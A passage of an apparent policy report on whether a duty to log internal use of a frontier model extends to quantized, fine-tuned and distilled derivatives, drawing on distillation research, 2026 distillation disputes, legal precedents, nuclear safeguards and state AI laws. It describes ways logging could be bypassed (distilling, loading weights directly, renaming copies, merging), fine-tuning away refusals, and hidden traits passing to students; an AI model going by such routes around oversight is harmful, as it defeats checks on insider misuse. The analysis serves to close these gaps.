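Taking the most common answer from many attempts also raises the student's score. With 64 attempts at each AIME problem, DeepSeek's 7-billion-weight student scored 83.3%, above R1's average for a single attempt, though R1 reached 86.7% when it also used voting. An insider who has only the student may still be able to run it many times, and on problems with a single short answer, voting makes up for much of the lost ability.

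By 2026 distillation had become one of several stages in making a model, as with NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super, so it is hard to tell from the finished model's score how much the teacher model contributed.

### Where students fall short

Distilled models perform worst on tasks unlike those in the teacher outputs they were trained on. The smallest model distilled from R1 scored 28.9% on the AIME math exam, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o, but it scored 16 points lower than GPT-4o on both science and programming and would not have been considered the more capable model overall.

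Unfamiliar problems also widen the gap. The 2025 AIME was less likely than the earlier exam to have leaked into training data. R1's score slipped from 79.8% on the earlier exam to 75% on the new one, while the 7-billion-weight student fell from 52.3% to 39.0% in the retests by *A Sober Look*. The student's score therefore dropped from 66% of R1's to 52%. The size of this drop is uncertain because the exams have few problems, R1's new score rests on only 15 of them, and the student's scores varied by about 6 points between runs.

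The smallest student did even worse at following complicated instructions. On one measure in *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025), R1 scored 87.35 and the 1.5-billion-weight student scored 28.99. An ordinary Qwen model of the same size, prompted to reason step by step, scored 34.94. This is probably partly because the student started from a Qwen model specialised in maths. Even so, training on 800,000 samples from a much better model did not make it a good general assistant.

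There is less evidence on long tasks. The table above covers maths, science questions and short programming problems, none of which requires an agent to work for hours with software tools. It would be unwise to assume either that a student keeps the same share of its teacher's ability on such work or that it keeps none. The companies that Anthropic accused of distilling Claude had concentrated on coding, tool use and multi-step agent work, so they evidently expected those skills to transfer.

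### What a student costs

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied when distillation is worth its cost. Working at Apple, they trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights. The students learned from the teachers' full probabilities. The researchers measured each model's loss, its error in predicting text, which for ordinary training roughly follows the formula

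L = E + (A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ)ᵞ

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training tokens, and the other symbols are constants that the researchers estimate from experiments. E is the error that remains however large the model, because nobody can predict text perfectly. A student's loss depends on its own N and D, and also on its teacher's loss. The teacher's size and training data matter only through that one number.

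With enough data and compute, ordinary training does at least as well as distillation. With less than that, distillation gets better results for the same budget, provided that the teacher already exists or has other uses. The amount needed for ordinary training to catch up rises with the student's size. If a developer would have to train a teacher just to make one student, training the small model directly is the better choice. A frontier developer nearly always has a teacher already, so it has an economic reason to distill smaller models.

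A better teacher doesn't always make a better student. Beyond some level of teacher capability, the student can no longer match the teacher's predictions closely and performs worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. A company's most capable small model may therefore have learned from a middling teacher, and a rule that covered only models distilled from its top model would miss it. Busbridge and colleagues also found students that outperformed their teachers. However, they studied models far smaller than today's and measured how well those models predicted English web text, which is only loosely related to skill at a particular task.

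D3 learned from 4 trillion tokens, but DeepSeek's approach needs far fewer. If a developer's staff generate 800,000 samples with M, averaging 5,000 tokens each, M performs about 3.2×10²¹ operations, at two operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a 40-billion-weight model once on those 4 billion tokens takes another 9.6×10²⁰ operations. Each figure is about a thousandth of the corresponding figure for D3, and together they come to less than half the compute used to fine-tune D2. A large developer could easily run such a job without anyone outside the team noticing.

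### Refusals and hidden traits

A student model may acquire its teacher's skills without its tendency to refuse harmful requests. Anthropic expects that models made by unauthorised distillation are unlikely to keep Claude's safeguards. It gave no measurements, but the expectation is reasonable, because a student model learns to refuse from examples of refusal, and a collection of solutions to programming problems will contain few of them. A model distilled by an insider could therefore be close to guardrail-free, even if nobody intended that.

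Traits can also pass to a student through data that seem unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A student fine-tuned on those numbers also came to prefer owls, even after the researchers had filtered the data. The effect generally appeared only when teacher and student started from the same base model or very similar ones, so it would be unlikely in a student built from scratch, like D3. But developers often start a student from a model related to its teacher, and a hidden loyalty might then pass to the student without a reviewer finding any sign of it in the training data.

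### The distillation disputes of 2026

Google distils its own larger Gemini models into the fast Gemini Flash models, as Toner noted, and nobody objects. The disputes concern outsiders who bought or otherwise obtained access to a model and used its answers to train a competitor. These outsiders never had that model's weights, so their cases are evidence of how much capability outputs alone can transfer.

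In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs, according to the online journal Just Security. The same month, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

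In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million Claude responses (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In September, it attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day from more than 3,500 accounts, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that one distillation case involved a Fable or Mythos-class model, the company's most capable kind.

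MiniMax's alleged total is about 16 times the 800,000 samples that DeepSeek used for its R1 students, and Alibaba's is nearly 190 times. Exchanges differ in length and usefulness, but judging by the R1 students, the alleged campaigns collected ample text to change what a model can do.

US agencies claim that distillation explains much of the success of the Chinese companies they accuse of it. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), a joint security advisory issued in September by the NSA, CISA and FBI, calls distillation the "critical core" of how six Chinese companies develop AI. It alleges that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. It also calls DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because the figure excludes the cost of obtaining other models' outputs.

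The advisory's list of teacher models for DeepSeek's R1 and V3 includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after the original R1. They could have contributed only to later versions, so R1's first results aren't evidence of what those teachers passed on.

Toner, who testified five months before the advisory, saw strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models but thought it unlikely to be the main reason they kept up. She told the senators that distillation can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a whole model. According to IAPS's policy memo *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), the British government put the leading Chinese open-weight models about eight months behind the US frontier in the spring of 2026, a gap that distillation had probably helped to narrow. Separating the effect of distillation from that of the companies' own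 research would require retraining one of these models without the American models' outputs, which only its developer could do.

The accused companies and their defenders dispute the charges or their significance. The Chinese newspaper Global Times quoted Tian Feng, formerly of the AI company SenseTime, who called distillation a common industry technique and the accusations an attempt to hold China back. Chen and Zhang (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Johnson (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that when OpenAI accused people associated with Moonshot on 30 September, it offered no hard evidence for the connection. The accusers could count the traffic in their own records, but they had to infer who sent it and what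 it contributed to a finished model.

### Logging how a student was made and how people use it

The disputes also show that a provider can detect and trace distillation through the teacher model's usage logs. Anthropic's investigators used request metadata to trace some accounts to specific researchers at DeepSeek. They looked for large numbers of similar prompts aimed at one skill, since any single prompt might seem harmless. They detected MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, they saw MiniMax redirect nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

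Anthropic could follow the making of MiniMax's model in this way because the answers came from Anthropic's own servers. Its logs did not record use of the finished model elsewhere. The same would happen inside a company that logged only M. If staff made D3 through M's logged interface, the log would contain the prompts, the answers and the requester's name. An investigator could later compare those answers with D3's training data. But if an executive then asked D3 for help in planning a takeover, M's log would not record the conversation.

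Records of distillation are easier to miss when the distiller works inside the company. Outside distillers stood out partly because they used fraudulent accounts and sent unusual traffic. An employee who generates 4 billion tokens of training data may be doing their normal work under their own name. The log entry would be accurate, but a reviewer couldn't learn from it what the resulting model was for.

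Some ways of training a student model add no new entries to the teacher's usage log. When engineers train on the teacher's probabilities, the training program may load the teacher's weights directly and bypass the serving software that writes the log. A student can also learn from old conversations. *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (Martindale, 2026) describes buying other people's conversations as a method that developers find hard to stop. The teacher's log records those conversations under the names of users who had nothing to do with the student.

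A usage log that stores full inputs and outputs can also serve as a training set for a student model. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of stored transcripts after its cybersecurity incidents, far more than the 800,000 samples used to train the R1 students. A developer that logs everything its best model writes therefore needs to record who reads and copies the log.

A distilled model can itself be used to train another model. If staff use D3's answers to train a fourth model, the requests go to D3, so M's log records neither the new model's creation nor its use.

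## Does a duty to log one checkpoint lapse when the checkpoint is changed?

Suppose M's developer has promised to log every use of checkpoint M, and the whole staff then switches to D1, the 4-bit copy. The log gains no new entries, yet the developer has technically kept its promise. A lawyer could defend this reading, but it defeats the purpose of the log. The remedy is to attach the duty to something other than a single checkpoint, though each alternative has its own gaps.

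### The argument that the duty lapses

The argument runs as follows:

1. The duty names one artefact, checkpoint M.
2. A model with altered weights is a different artefact.
3. So the duty does not reach a model with altered weights.

The first premise is true of fewer proposals than one might expect. Adler's *AI companies' unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* and Forethought both asked for logs of internal use without tying them to a particular checkpoint. But an engineer has to turn a broad policy into software settings, and the easiest way is to list model names or hashes. The list then unintentionally covers only M, although the policy covers every frontier model.

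Forethought does recommend hashing a model's weights straight after training, but for a different purpose, which is to detect tampering, where any change matters.

Whether the second premise is true depends on what counts as the same thing. It is true by definition for checkpoints, because changing a single weight produces a different checkpoint. But people often use a looser standard. In the Ship of Theseus puzzle, the owners replace a ship's planks one at a time until none of the originals remain. Anyone who thinks it is still the same ship must be identifying it by something other than its planks.

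Ferrario (2026), in *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity*, argues that an AI system stays the same over time if it keeps its intended function, has to meet the same requirements to count as working properly, and meets them to the same degree. D1 largely meets this standard, since it does the same jobs as M under the same requirements and nearly as well. A strict reader could object that "nearly as well" is not "to the same degree", though Ferrario allows changes that the system's documentation provided for in advance.

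Refusing dangerous requests was one of M's requirements, so on Ferrario's account a version that engineers have retrained to comply with any request is a different system. If the duty to log follows the system, it ends at the version that most needs a log. This is not a fault in Ferrario's account, which interprets the European Union's AI Act. Under that law, a substantial modification to a high-risk system triggers a new assessment, so finding that the system is different adds a duty, whereas in the lapse argument the same finding removes one.

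The ship is also an imperfect comparison because M doesn't turn into D1. Both exist after quantization, so the question is whether two models that exist at the same time count as the same model. Ferrario argues that the AI Act has no test of its own for this, and imagines a dispute over two face-recognition systems for airports. They come from one vendor, rely on the same underlying models and passed the same tests, but one is faster and costs far more. The officials say they are buying the same device twice, while the vendor insists the faster one is a different product. A developer could take both positions by advertising D1 as a faster M but treating it as a separate model in the log.

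Even if both premises are true, the conclusion also requires assuming that the duty covers only what it literally names. Fine-tuning and distillation both involve running M, so even on this literal reading the developer must log the making of D2 and D3, though not their later use.

The literal reading gives an odder result for low-rank adapters, the small add-on files described earlier, because the duty then depends on how the model is stored. Every conversation is a use of M if the server loads M's original file and applies an adapter while it runs, but not if an engineer has permanently added the same adapter to the weights and saved the result. The two arrangements give practically the same answers.

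### Purpose against fair notice

The natural reply to the lapse argument appeals to the purpose of the logging duty. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) identifies the concern that power could become concentrated within AI companies, or that insiders could misuse highly capable internal systems without outside oversight. An insider who asks D1 for help gets much the same help as from M. A duty that doesn't cover D1 would fail to serve its purpose, because the developer could escape it by rounding M's weights, which its engineers would want to do anyway to save money.

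But people need to know in advance which rules bind them. The classic American statement of this principle is the Supreme Court's *McBoyle v. United States* (1931). McBoyle had transported a stolen aeroplane from Illinois to Oklahoma and was convicted under a law on stolen motor vehicles. That law listed cars, trucks, motorcycles and "any other self-propelled vehicle not designed for running on rails". An aeroplane fits those words, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Justice Holmes wrote that people take "vehicle" to mean something that moves on land, and that judges should not stretch a statute just because a similar policy seems to apply. He added that aeroplanes were well known when Congress passed the law in 1919, but nobody mentioned them in the debates.

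That last point is a problem for the argument from purpose. Quantized and fine-tuned copies are also well known, so a drafter who writes "checkpoint M" in 2026 without mentioning them may appear to have left them out deliberately.

How much this matters depends on who bears the duty and what they risk. McBoyle faced prison, and courts generally expect more precision from criminal laws than from civil rules or contracts. A developer that wrote its own promise and makes its own derivatives can hardly claim surprise about D1. An individual engineer sometimes can, because someone who receives a small model under an internal code name may have no way of knowing that it was distilled from M.

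Lawmakers have found a way to write broad rules without trapping such people. The US Analogue Act of 1986 extends drug controls to substances "substantially similar" to those already listed. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man who sold "bath salts" with effects like those of cocaine. Some of his labels said the product contained none of a list of controlled substances or their analogues. The government accepted that it had to prove similarity both in chemical structure and in actual or intended effect. The Court held that the government also had to prove the seller knew either that the substance was controlled or what features made it an analogue. The jury instructions hadn't fully conveyed this, so the Court sent the case back. It also observed that a knowledge requirement eases concerns about vagueness.

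A logging rule could similarly cover models that resemble M in origin and ability, but penalise only employees who knew about either. The developer could bear a stricter duty because it can find out. The need for fair notice is therefore a good reason to mention derivatives in the rule rather than exempt them.

### Identifier, place, lineage or capability

A drafter can attach the duty to an identifier (a name or a hash). A duty attached to a place, such as an endpoint (the network address where software receives requests for a model) or a whole cluster of chips, covers whatever runs there. Forethought suggests something like this for models without guardrails, which staff could reach only through interfaces that log and monitor use. A duty attached to lineage covers M and every model made from it. A duty attached to capability covers any model that scores above some cut-off, whatever its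 origin.

| Duty attached to | D1 (4-bit copy) | D2 (fine-tuned) | D3 (student) | What it catches needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M's hash | No | No | No | Routine runs of M, such as automated software tests |
| M's endpoint | Only if it runs there | Only if it runs there | Only if it runs there | Harmless models at the same address |
| A whole cluster | While it runs there | While it runs there | While it runs there | Every small model and trial run on those chips |
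| Lineage | Yes | Yes | Yes, if training on outputs counts | Weak descendants, such as a spam filter trained on M's answers |
| Capability | Almost certainly | Probably | Depends on the test and the cut-off | Models no better than those anyone can download |

If the logging duty applies to whatever runs on a particular cluster, nobody has to decide whether two models are the same. However, the duty doesn't cover a copy of M on another cluster, so it is only as reliable as the developer's control over M's weights.

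Capability comes closest to the purpose, and it is the only one of the four that covers a powerful model with no connection to M, wherever that model runs. But it does worst on fair notice, because nobody can tell whether the duty applies until someone has tested the model. Lineage does much better on notice, because the person who makes D2 knows that it started from M.

### Harder cases than D1, D2 and D3

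Suppose an employee copies M's file and calls it "test-model-7". A duty attached to M's name doesn't cover the copy. A duty attached to M's hash does, but somebody has to compute the hash to identify it. Large models are usually stored in several files, and saving the same weights in another format or dividing them differently between files changes the hashes. Engineers can avoid this by hashing the weights themselves in a fixed order. Duties attached to lineage or capability also cover the copy in principle, but if nobody has recorded its origin or tested it, it looks like any other unknown file.

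A duty covering "M and models made from it" misses earlier checkpoints from M's training run, because M was made from them. A checkpoint saved the day before M may be just as capable, and one saved before M learned to refuse dangerous requests may be more worrying. Staff also have time to use such versions. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was available inside the company for at least six weeks before it was announced, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues. If the duty names the released checkpoint, it may miss most of that period. Extending the duty to the whole training run would cover these earlier versions, but it would also cover checkpoints from the first hours, which can barely produce a sentence.

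Merging raises the question of how much ancestry is enough. Engineers can combine two models of the same design by averaging their weights:

W = aW₁ + (1 − a)W₂

Here W₁ and W₂ are corresponding weights in the two models, and a is the share that comes from the first. A rule that assumes a model has one parent doesn't settle how to treat a merged model, which has two. A rule that counts any parent covers the merged model whether M's share is a half or a thousandth. Setting a minimum share wouldn't help much, because a model's share of the weights doesn't show how much of the merged model's ability came from it. A capability test doesn't depend on shares, and it also covers cases where two modest specialist models cross the cut-off only once someone merges them.

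A logging rule based on lineage is hard to limit sensibly when one student model is used to train another. Suppose staff train a model, D4, on D3's answers. A rule that covers only models trained on M's outputs would miss D4, because M wrote none of its training text. If the rule also covers descendants of descendants, it has no natural limit. Most of the developer's new models might count as descendants within a few years, because text written by M will get into the developer's code, documents and training data.

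Counting generations isn't a good way to draw the line either, because a developer can improve a student with further training at any step. If each student scored 90% as high as its teacher, the fifth generation would score 59% as high as M and the tenth 35%. With further training, though, a tenth-generation student might be weaker or stronger than M.

A long series of small changes is the case most likely to arise without anyone planning it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, explain that an internal model has no release dates that force its developer to pause for testing. Teams can keep fine-tuning it on company data, connect it to new tools and split it into variants that develop separately. They describe a model that its developer assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may be substantially more capable, although the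 company judged each change immaterial. The laws they examined largely let the company decide whether a change is material.

Suppose that each day's changes raise the model's score by 0.5%, and that the company must act when a change exceeds 5%. If it compares each version with the previous day's, it never has to act, even though the score is 35% higher after 60 days. If it compares each version with the last one it fully assessed, it has to act on the tenth day. The previous day's version is the wrong baseline because each version can be "practically the same model" as the one before it even when the sixtieth is no longer practically the same as the first.

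If the duty identifies the model by M's hash, it lapses after the first day, when the hash stops matching. A duty defined by lineage still applies, since each version comes from the one before, and one defined by location applies as long as the model stays there. A duty defined by capability also covers the later versions, provided that tests are frequent and measure each version against a fixed cut-off.

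Lineage therefore seems the best way to decide where a logging duty begins, because the maker of a derivative knows its parent from the first day. A rule based on lineage also needs separate provisions for earlier checkpoints from the same training run and for unrelated models of similar ability, as well as a condition for ending the duty.

### How secrets and nuclear material keep their status

Under US rules on classified information and international rules on nuclear material, a restriction usually survives when the restricted thing changes form. Neither set of rules mentions AI, and the comparison with model weights here is only an analogy.

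The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) requires anyone who paraphrases or restates classified information in a new document to mark that document to match its source. The order calls this derivative classification. The writer doesn't need original classification authority, but must be identifiable by name or personal identifier.

Several of the order's rules fit the hard cases well. Plain copying doesn't count as derivative classification, because a copy of a secret is the same secret, and information stays classified even if someone leaves off a required marking. Under such a rule, a renamed copy of M would still have to be logged. A document with several classified sources must list them and take the longest period of secrecy among them, so a merged model would inherit the strictest duty of any parent. The order also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified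 items if together they reveal something new that needs protection. The same reasoning would apply to a series of changes that matter only in combination.

The comparison does not extend to finding what the new version has inherited. A reader can see which paragraphs of a memo restate a secret, and the order requires agencies to mark those portions separately, but nobody can mark the portion of D3's weights that holds M's skill at finding software flaws. An official can also write an unclassified summary by leaving the secret out, but omission is less reliable with models. In Hinton and colleagues' experiment, for example, the student network learned to recognise a 3 without seeing one in training.

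Classification is also a poor model for deciding who can lift a logging duty. The official who classified something, or that official's supervisor, can generally declassify it. That is reasonable when the aim is to keep secrets from outsiders, but executives shouldn't be able to lift a duty meant to restrain them. Under the order, officials who have significant doubt about whether to classify something must not classify it. The opposite default makes more sense for logging, since an unnecessary log entry does much less harm than an unnecessary secret.

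The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses checks called nuclear safeguards to verify that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA's rules in *The Agency's Safeguards System* (1968) applied safeguards to material on several grounds. One was place, which brought in material that a covered facility had produced, processed or used. Another was lineage, which brought in material produced "in or by the use of" safeguarded material.

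The words "by the use of" also cover material that contains nothing from its parent. For example, neutrons from safeguarded fuel in a reactor can turn separate uranium into plutonium that contains none of the fuel's atoms. D3 is related to M in much the same way, because it gained its ability from M without receiving any of M's weights.

The IAEA's treatment of mixtures is less useful, because a merged model can't be divided as neatly as plutonium. Under the 1968 rules, if safeguarded material supplied less than 30% of a reactor's fissionable isotopes, only a matching fraction of the new material came under safeguards. A 20% share, for example, put 20% of the plutonium under safeguards. Applying the same rule to a merged model by logging one conversation in five would be little use against someone who needed only a few conversations.

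Later agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty moved away from basing safeguards on lineage. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* applies safeguards to all source or special fissionable material in a country's peaceful nuclear activities. This is closer to attaching a logging duty to a model's capability, because the safeguards depend on the kind of material, not its history.

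More importantly, that document limits when safeguards can end. Fattah and Khlebnikov's *A Proposal for Technical Criteria for Termination of Safeguards for Materials* quotes paragraph 11, which allows this only when the material has been consumed, is too diluted for any relevant nuclear use, or has become "practicably irrecoverable". Processing the material into another form is not enough, and the IAEA makes the decision, not the plant's operator. A logging duty could work the same way. It would cover D1, D2 and D3 from the moment staff made them, and each would stay covered until someone independent of its users determined that it was too weak to matter.

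This would require a workable definition of "too weak", and nuclear experts have found a similar term hard to define. Hogue, Moran and colleagues, in *Algorithm for Establishing Safeguards Termination Concentration Limits*, say that defining "practicably irrecoverable" objectively and verifiably is a significant challenge. Experts whom the IAEA consulted in 2016 recommended that recovering material from waste should be less attractive than getting it some other way. For plutonium and enriched uranium, they wanted recovery to take ten times the effort of producing similar material from ore.

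Hogue and colleagues break recovery into five steps, from opening the container to producing a purified oxide, and score the effort of each against the same step for uranium ore. For waste set in ceramic, they score opening the container at twice the effort and grinding at two and a half times. They acknowledge that these scores, which rest on expert judgement, are somewhat subjective. The equivalent question here is whether rebuilding M's ability from D3 would be harder than getting that ability elsewhere, for instance from a model that anyone can download.

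The nuclear comparison is limited because moving nuclear material doesn't create more of it. If a kilogram leaves a store, the store holds a kilogram less, and inspectors can find the loss by checking the store's records against its contents. Copying M leaves the original in place, so even a perfect inventory would show nothing missing.

Diluted uranium is also harder to recover than a weakened model's abilities. Recovering uranium from ceramic waste takes crushing, hot acid and chemical separation. A badly quantized model can regain much of its lost ability with some further training, as the 3-bit model in *Right On Q* did. An exemption from logging should therefore apply only to the tested version of a derivative, and the duty to log should return as soon as anyone trains it again.

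## How have lawmakers defined derivatives of a frontier model?

Lawmakers have mostly defined derivatives either by whether they copy a parent model's weights or by how much computing went into training them. Both approaches can cover a compressed copy such as D1, but they cover fine-tuned models such as D2 unevenly and can miss a distilled model such as D3.

None of the frontier AI laws in California, New York, Illinois or the European Union requires a developer to log how its own staff use its most capable models. Their definitions do determine which versions of a model a developer has to assess and report on, and anyone drafting a logging rule would probably start from them.

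### What the laws require instead of usage logs

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53), passed in 2025, has applied since January 2026. Its strictest requirements apply to large frontier developers, which have trained or begun training a model above a compute threshold and, with their affiliates, earn more than $500 million a year. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use of their models. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, they must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

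New York and Illinois have adopted most of the same text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as sharing one regulatory template. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours. New York will start enforcing its law in January 2027. Illinois will require developers to register from the same month, and to publish frameworks and hire independent auditors from January 2028.

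A risk summary, unlike a usage log, wouldn't show what a particular executive asked D1 to do. It might state that the company had considered misuse by staff and judged it unlikely. Kwon and Casper point out that California and New York regulators receive summaries rather than the underlying evaluation data, and that neither law gives them a way to check whether a summary is accurate.

The summaries may not address a seizure of power. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. If an executive used a model to take power and supervised it closely, the incident could fall outside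 all three categories.

SB 53 could still make a voluntary logging promise binding, because California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to follow its own published framework. If a company wrote in its framework that it logs all internal use of its frontier models, a court might have to decide whether "frontier models" included D2.

The logging rules in the EU's AI Act cover high-risk systems, a category based on uses such as hiring and border control, and they don't apply yet. They would not normally cover an employee's use of a general-purpose model for political advice.

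Kwon and Casper list continuous logging among the options for future regulation, meaning auditable records of a system's changes, capability tests and incidents. A regulator would learn from a record of changes that D2 exists, which is a necessary first step, but someone would still have to log what people did with it.

### Who decides when a model has changed?

Kwon and Casper found three weaknesses in how the EU, California, New York and a proposed federal law handle models used inside a company. The rules often don't make clear whether they cover internal use, assessments happen at fixed points while the models keep changing, and regulators depend on the company to tell them which models exist. Derivatives make each weakness worse, since every variant derived from an assessed model adds to what regulators can't see.

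The state laws require a developer to review its risk assessments when deciding to deploy a frontier model "or use it extensively internally". None of them defines "extensively", which could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company relies on the results. A small group of executives consulting D2 every day might not count as extensive use, even though their use is the most important to log.

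Developers also have considerable freedom to decide when a derivative needs a new public report. They must publish one when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one, and they describe in their own frameworks how they determine which modifications are substantial. Deployment means making the model available to a third party, so a version that stays inside the company doesn't need a report, however much it has changed.

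The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models ties reassessment to events such as a material change in capability, access to more tools or more computing power at the time of use. For a model that changes every week, this works better than a fixed schedule. But a provider has to act only when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its earlier safety case has been materially undermined, and it makes that judgement itself. A model that changes a little every day may therefore never trigger a reassessment.

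A federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy ask developers for code, training data and model weights. That could reveal a lot about derivatives, but officials would first have to know whom to ask and what to ask for. New York's registration rule partly solves this by making large developers identify themselves, but it doesn't require them to list their internal models.

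### SB 1047 and the idea of a copy

California's earlier bill, SB 1047, contained the most explicit definition of a derivative. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because it focused on the largest and most expensive models while smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. AGORA, a database of AI policy, has an unofficial copy of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024).

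The bill applied to a "covered model", which took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. A "covered model derivative" was any of the following:

- an unmodified copy of a covered model
- a copy with changes made after training that did not involve fine-tuning
- a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million
- a copy combined with other software

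Fine-tuning a covered model would have created a new covered model if it used at least 3×10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

Applying these rules requires a price for compute. Suppose that renting one chip costs $2 an hour and that it performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 1.44×10¹⁸ an hour. The real price per operation varies with the chip, the contract and how efficiently engineers use the chip.

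| Job | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training M | 1.2×10²⁶ | 83 million | $167 million |
| Fine-tuning M to make D2 | 10²² | 6,900 | $14,000 |
| Generating D3's training text with M | 3.3×10²⁴ | 2.3 million | $4.6 million |
| Training D3 on that text | 10²⁴ | 690,000 | $1.4 million |

At these prices M is a covered model. D1 is a derivative, since quantization is a change made after training that doesn't involve fine-tuning. D2 appears not to be one, because under a literal reading of the bill a fine-tuned copy is a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, and D2's cost about a seven-hundredth of that. The drafters probably didn't intend to leave out cheap fine-tuning. A court might still have counted D2 as a derivative by treating it as a copy combined with other software, because almost any model in use runs inside some larger program.

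This gap would have affected the models that most worry people who want usage logs. Engineers can remove a model's refusals with a small amount of fine-tuning, and the result might be neither a covered model nor a derivative. If they instead removed the refusals by editing the weights directly, without new data, the result would be a derivative, even though the two models might behave the same way.

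D3 falls outside the definition because every item on the list begins with a copy of a covered model, and D3 isn't a copy.

In other respects the bill came closer to requiring logs than the laws that followed it. Its duties applied before a developer used a covered model or derivative for almost any purpose beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, so internal use counted. The developer had to take reasonable care to ensure that the actions of its models and their derivatives could be reliably attributed to them, which would be hard to do without records. It also had to be able to shut down every derivative it controlled, which would require knowing what derivatives it had and where they were running.

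### Counting later training towards 10²⁶

SB 53 drops the term "derivative". It defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, regardless of cost. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to an earlier model. Texts from the New York State Senate and Illinois General Assembly use nearly the same wording.

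For D2 the sum is 1.2×10²⁶ + 10²², or about 1.2×10²⁶, so D2 is a frontier model. Even a minute of fine-tuning would have been enough, because the compute spent on its parent counts toward its total. This is a clear improvement on SB 1047. D1 is also covered. If it counts as a separate model, its original training run is the same as M's. Otherwise, it is M in a smaller file.

Adding up the compute also deals with the problem of many small changes, provided that the changes consist of further training. Suppose a model took 9.5×10²⁵ operations to train, and its developer uses another 10²⁴ each month to train it further. The total reaches exactly 10²⁶ after five months and passes the threshold in the sixth, although each month's training is only 1% of the threshold. The developer can't avoid this result by calling each change minor.

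The three laws are less clear about merged models. If engineers average the weights of two models that each took 6×10²⁵ operations to train, the combined training compute is 1.2×10²⁶ operations. But the definition refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model", in the singular, and averaging weights takes almost no compute. A developer could therefore argue that only one of the original models' compute counts, which would leave the merged model below the threshold.

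D3 is clearly not a frontier model under any of the three state laws. Its training started from scratch, so no earlier model's compute could count toward its total, and it used 10²⁴ operations, 1% of the threshold. Adding the operations M used to generate D3's training text brings the total to 4.3×10²⁴, about 4% of the threshold.

The California Legislature expected the definition to need revision. By 1 January 2027, and every year after, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update it. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they will be covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. A test based on compute does fairly well on the first two criteria, but it is much more doubtful that an outsider could check the compute total for a model that never leaves the company.

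### New York's deleted distillation clause

The first version of New York's law covered some distilled models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) had two definitions of a frontier model. The first required more than 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million. The second covered a model made by "applying knowledge distillation" to a model of the first kind, if the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million.

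The bill defined knowledge distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". By including output, the drafters recognised that ability can pass between models without any weights changing hands. But each of the other conditions excluded something:

- Supervised learning means learning from given answers. A student that learned by reinforcement learning, with the teacher grading its attempts, might not count.
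- The student had to be smaller than its teacher, so a student of equal size escaped.
- The student had to have similar capabilities, and the bill did not explain how to measure this. DeepSeek's 32-billion-weight student would have a fair claim to similarity, but the smallest one would not.
- The teacher had to meet the first definition, so a model trained on D3's answers would escape even if D3 was covered.

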